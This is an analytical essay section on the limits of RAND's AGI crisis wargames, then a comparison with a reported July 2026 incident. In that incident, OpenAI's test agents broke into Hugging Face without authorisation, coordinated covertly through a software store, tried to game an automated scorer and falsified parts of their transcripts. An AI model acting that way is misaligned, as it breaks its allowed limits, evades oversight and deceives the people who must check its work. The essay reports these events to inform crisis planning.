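Organisers could test how well their games predict real decisions by gaming ones due within a few months, such as whether an ally will restrict exports of AI chips. They would record the players' answer in a sealed file before each decision and count how often it matched the outcome. Twenty such forecasts would be better evidence of forecasting skill than any number of games about 2030, because the results of those games can't be checked yet.

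### The arithmetic of few runs

All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing, but four runs are too few to be conclusive. Even if only half of all possible groups would ask for a channel, there would be about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) that all four did, which is unlikely but not very surprising.

Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which n runs in a row without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. This rate, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

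| Runs, all showing the behaviour | How often it could still fail to appear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

We can infer even less from results that differed between runs. Players in two of the four runs discussed what to tell the public, so the true share of groups that would discuss it could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

Making many comparisons is a problem here, as it was in the CSIS experiment. If 20 topics each have a 50% chance of coming up in any run, then on average one or two will come up in all four runs by luck.

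These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. RAND's 26 games on loss of control used only five scenarios. If the scenario entirely determined how players behaved, the 26 games would amount to five observations, and the upper bound would rise from 11% to 45%. Four runs of a single scenario would amount to one observation about other crises, with an upper bound of 95%. Because groups playing the same scenario do differ, the effective number of observations is probably between the number of scenarios and the number of runs. Sharing a facilitator can also make runs less independent. If one person runs every session and always asks whether anyone should call Beijing, that question could explain why every group agrees.

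If an organiser has time for 12 runs, using them all on one scenario is better for learning how groups differ when they face the same crisis. Running four scenarios three times each, with different facilitators, is better for finding behaviour that might carry over to a crisis the scenarios didn't cover.

### Players, money and missing results

Designers influence more than the payoffs built into a strategy game, because they also decide what the crisis is. They can't avoid this influence, but organizers could expose it by giving two teams the same aim and having each write a scenario without consulting the other. If players of both scenarios ask for faster attribution, the demand is less likely to come from one writer's script. Outside reviewers would help too. Smith et al. thank two peer reviewers, but both were their own colleagues.

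RAND's invitees included policymakers who had expressed interest in AI and people whom its own AI experts recommended. Officials who think AGI is nonsense were probably less likely to be invited or to accept. A real crisis would involve officials who work on AI, but also others, such as a Treasury Secretary who had never thought about it. Organisers could record who declines and ask players on arrival how likely they think AGI is within five years. They should tell readers if only the players who expect AGI by then recommend drastic action.

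Most of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts rather than officials. Green's results suggest this matters less than one might expect, since students predicted the decisions of managers and union negotiators fairly well. But officials know things that students and analysts don't, such as which powers a department has and which requests it always refuses, so checking a wish list against existing plans is especially important when analysts wrote it.

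A player who recommends the wrong strike in an exercise causes no real deaths. Green's role-players also had nothing at stake and still did well, but they were arguing about pay and investment, which are very different from nuclear alerts. Players may be bolder than they would be in a real crisis because the consequences are imaginary, or more cautious because colleagues are watching. A facilitator could write to players privately the next day and ask whether they would sign their recommendation.

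Donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI may affect which scenarios RAND writes, even if they don't influence its findings. That wouldn't make the scenarios wrong, but it would be useful if funders with other interests paid for a few. In one, for example, a company's claim to have AGI could turn out to be hype after the government has already spent money on it.

RAND says it has run hundreds of simulations on AGI, but the published results in the previous section cover about a hundred at most. There may be innocent reasons for the gap, since some sessions will have been trials or private events for partners, but readers cannot tell whether the unpublished sessions went the same way as the published ones. Reports of sessions where the scenario bored the players, or where a group decided the rogue agents were no great threat, would be especially informative. RAND could publish a one-line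 entry for every session, giving the date, the scenario, the kinds of players and whether a report will follow.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Smith and colleagues published Robot Insurgency in October 2025. About nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

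*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

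| | Robot Insurgency | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known at first | A deadly attack by an unknown party | An AI agent system was responsible |
| Main unknown | What kind of attacker it was | Whose agents they were |
| Time to an answer | One week, fixed by the script | Nine days from the start of the break-in |
| Harm | 26 deaths and widespread disruption | Stolen credentials, source code and some internal data |
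| Where the agents ran | In systems around the world | Mainly on OpenAI's research computers |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to learn how a test was scored |
| Who could switch them off | Possibly nobody | OpenAI |

RAND's writers were right that agents might attack outside systems and that finding out who was behind it would take time. They deserve only modest credit, because Smith and colleagues say that experts already regularly discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. Writers who cover enough common fears will eventually match a real event. The similar delays are a coincidence too, since the week in the game was only the gap between two turns.

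The players' own requests are a better test. They wanted reliable ways to identify an AI agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Investigators needed to know both in July. On 16 July, Hugging Face could already say that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But it did not know which model powered the agents, or whether an attacker had used a hosted model or one that anyone can download (eSecurity Planet, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*).

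OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their own tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had come across one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

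Attribution thus took nine days from the start of the break-in, seven from its end and four from Hugging Face's announcement. Two companies made the attribution by comparing their findings. This is consistent with what players in Robot Insurgency had said, that the government would depend on network owners for information. But the players mostly asked for new government capabilities, while the quickest improvement in July would have been an earlier phone call between the companies.

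RAND's scenario included nothing like the warnings that preceded the OpenAI incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the cyber test and saw that agents were using a software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests two days later. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

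The attack also ended before OpenAI knew about it. METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and it doesn't know why so many stopped at once. Even with an off switch, OpenAI needed time to find everything it should turn off. It reported shutting down all work with the model family by 23 July, then found one more version still running on 29 July.

In the game, the agents did not communicate, and players wanted an expert analysis of the agents' psychology. METR's investigators could read the real agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. However, these records belonged to OpenAI, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A government in this position would need access to the developer's logs and a way to check them.

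METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They had to let the company remove non-public information, and they did not check OpenAI's report. The dates in the two documents are probably more dependable than the explanation of why the agents under investigation acted as they did.

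None of the crises in RAND's published accounts fits this event well. Even in the FlowGPT exercises, where the developer is domestic, criminals carry out the attacks. An exercise based on July 2026 could begin much earlier, when an engineer sees strange traffic from a test on a Friday night. By the second turn, the agents would have taken over an internal service, and stopping the test would delay a product. In the third, another company would announce a break-in. The players would include the engineer, an executive, the other company's security chief and a government cyber official, who would learn of the events only if another player decided to call.
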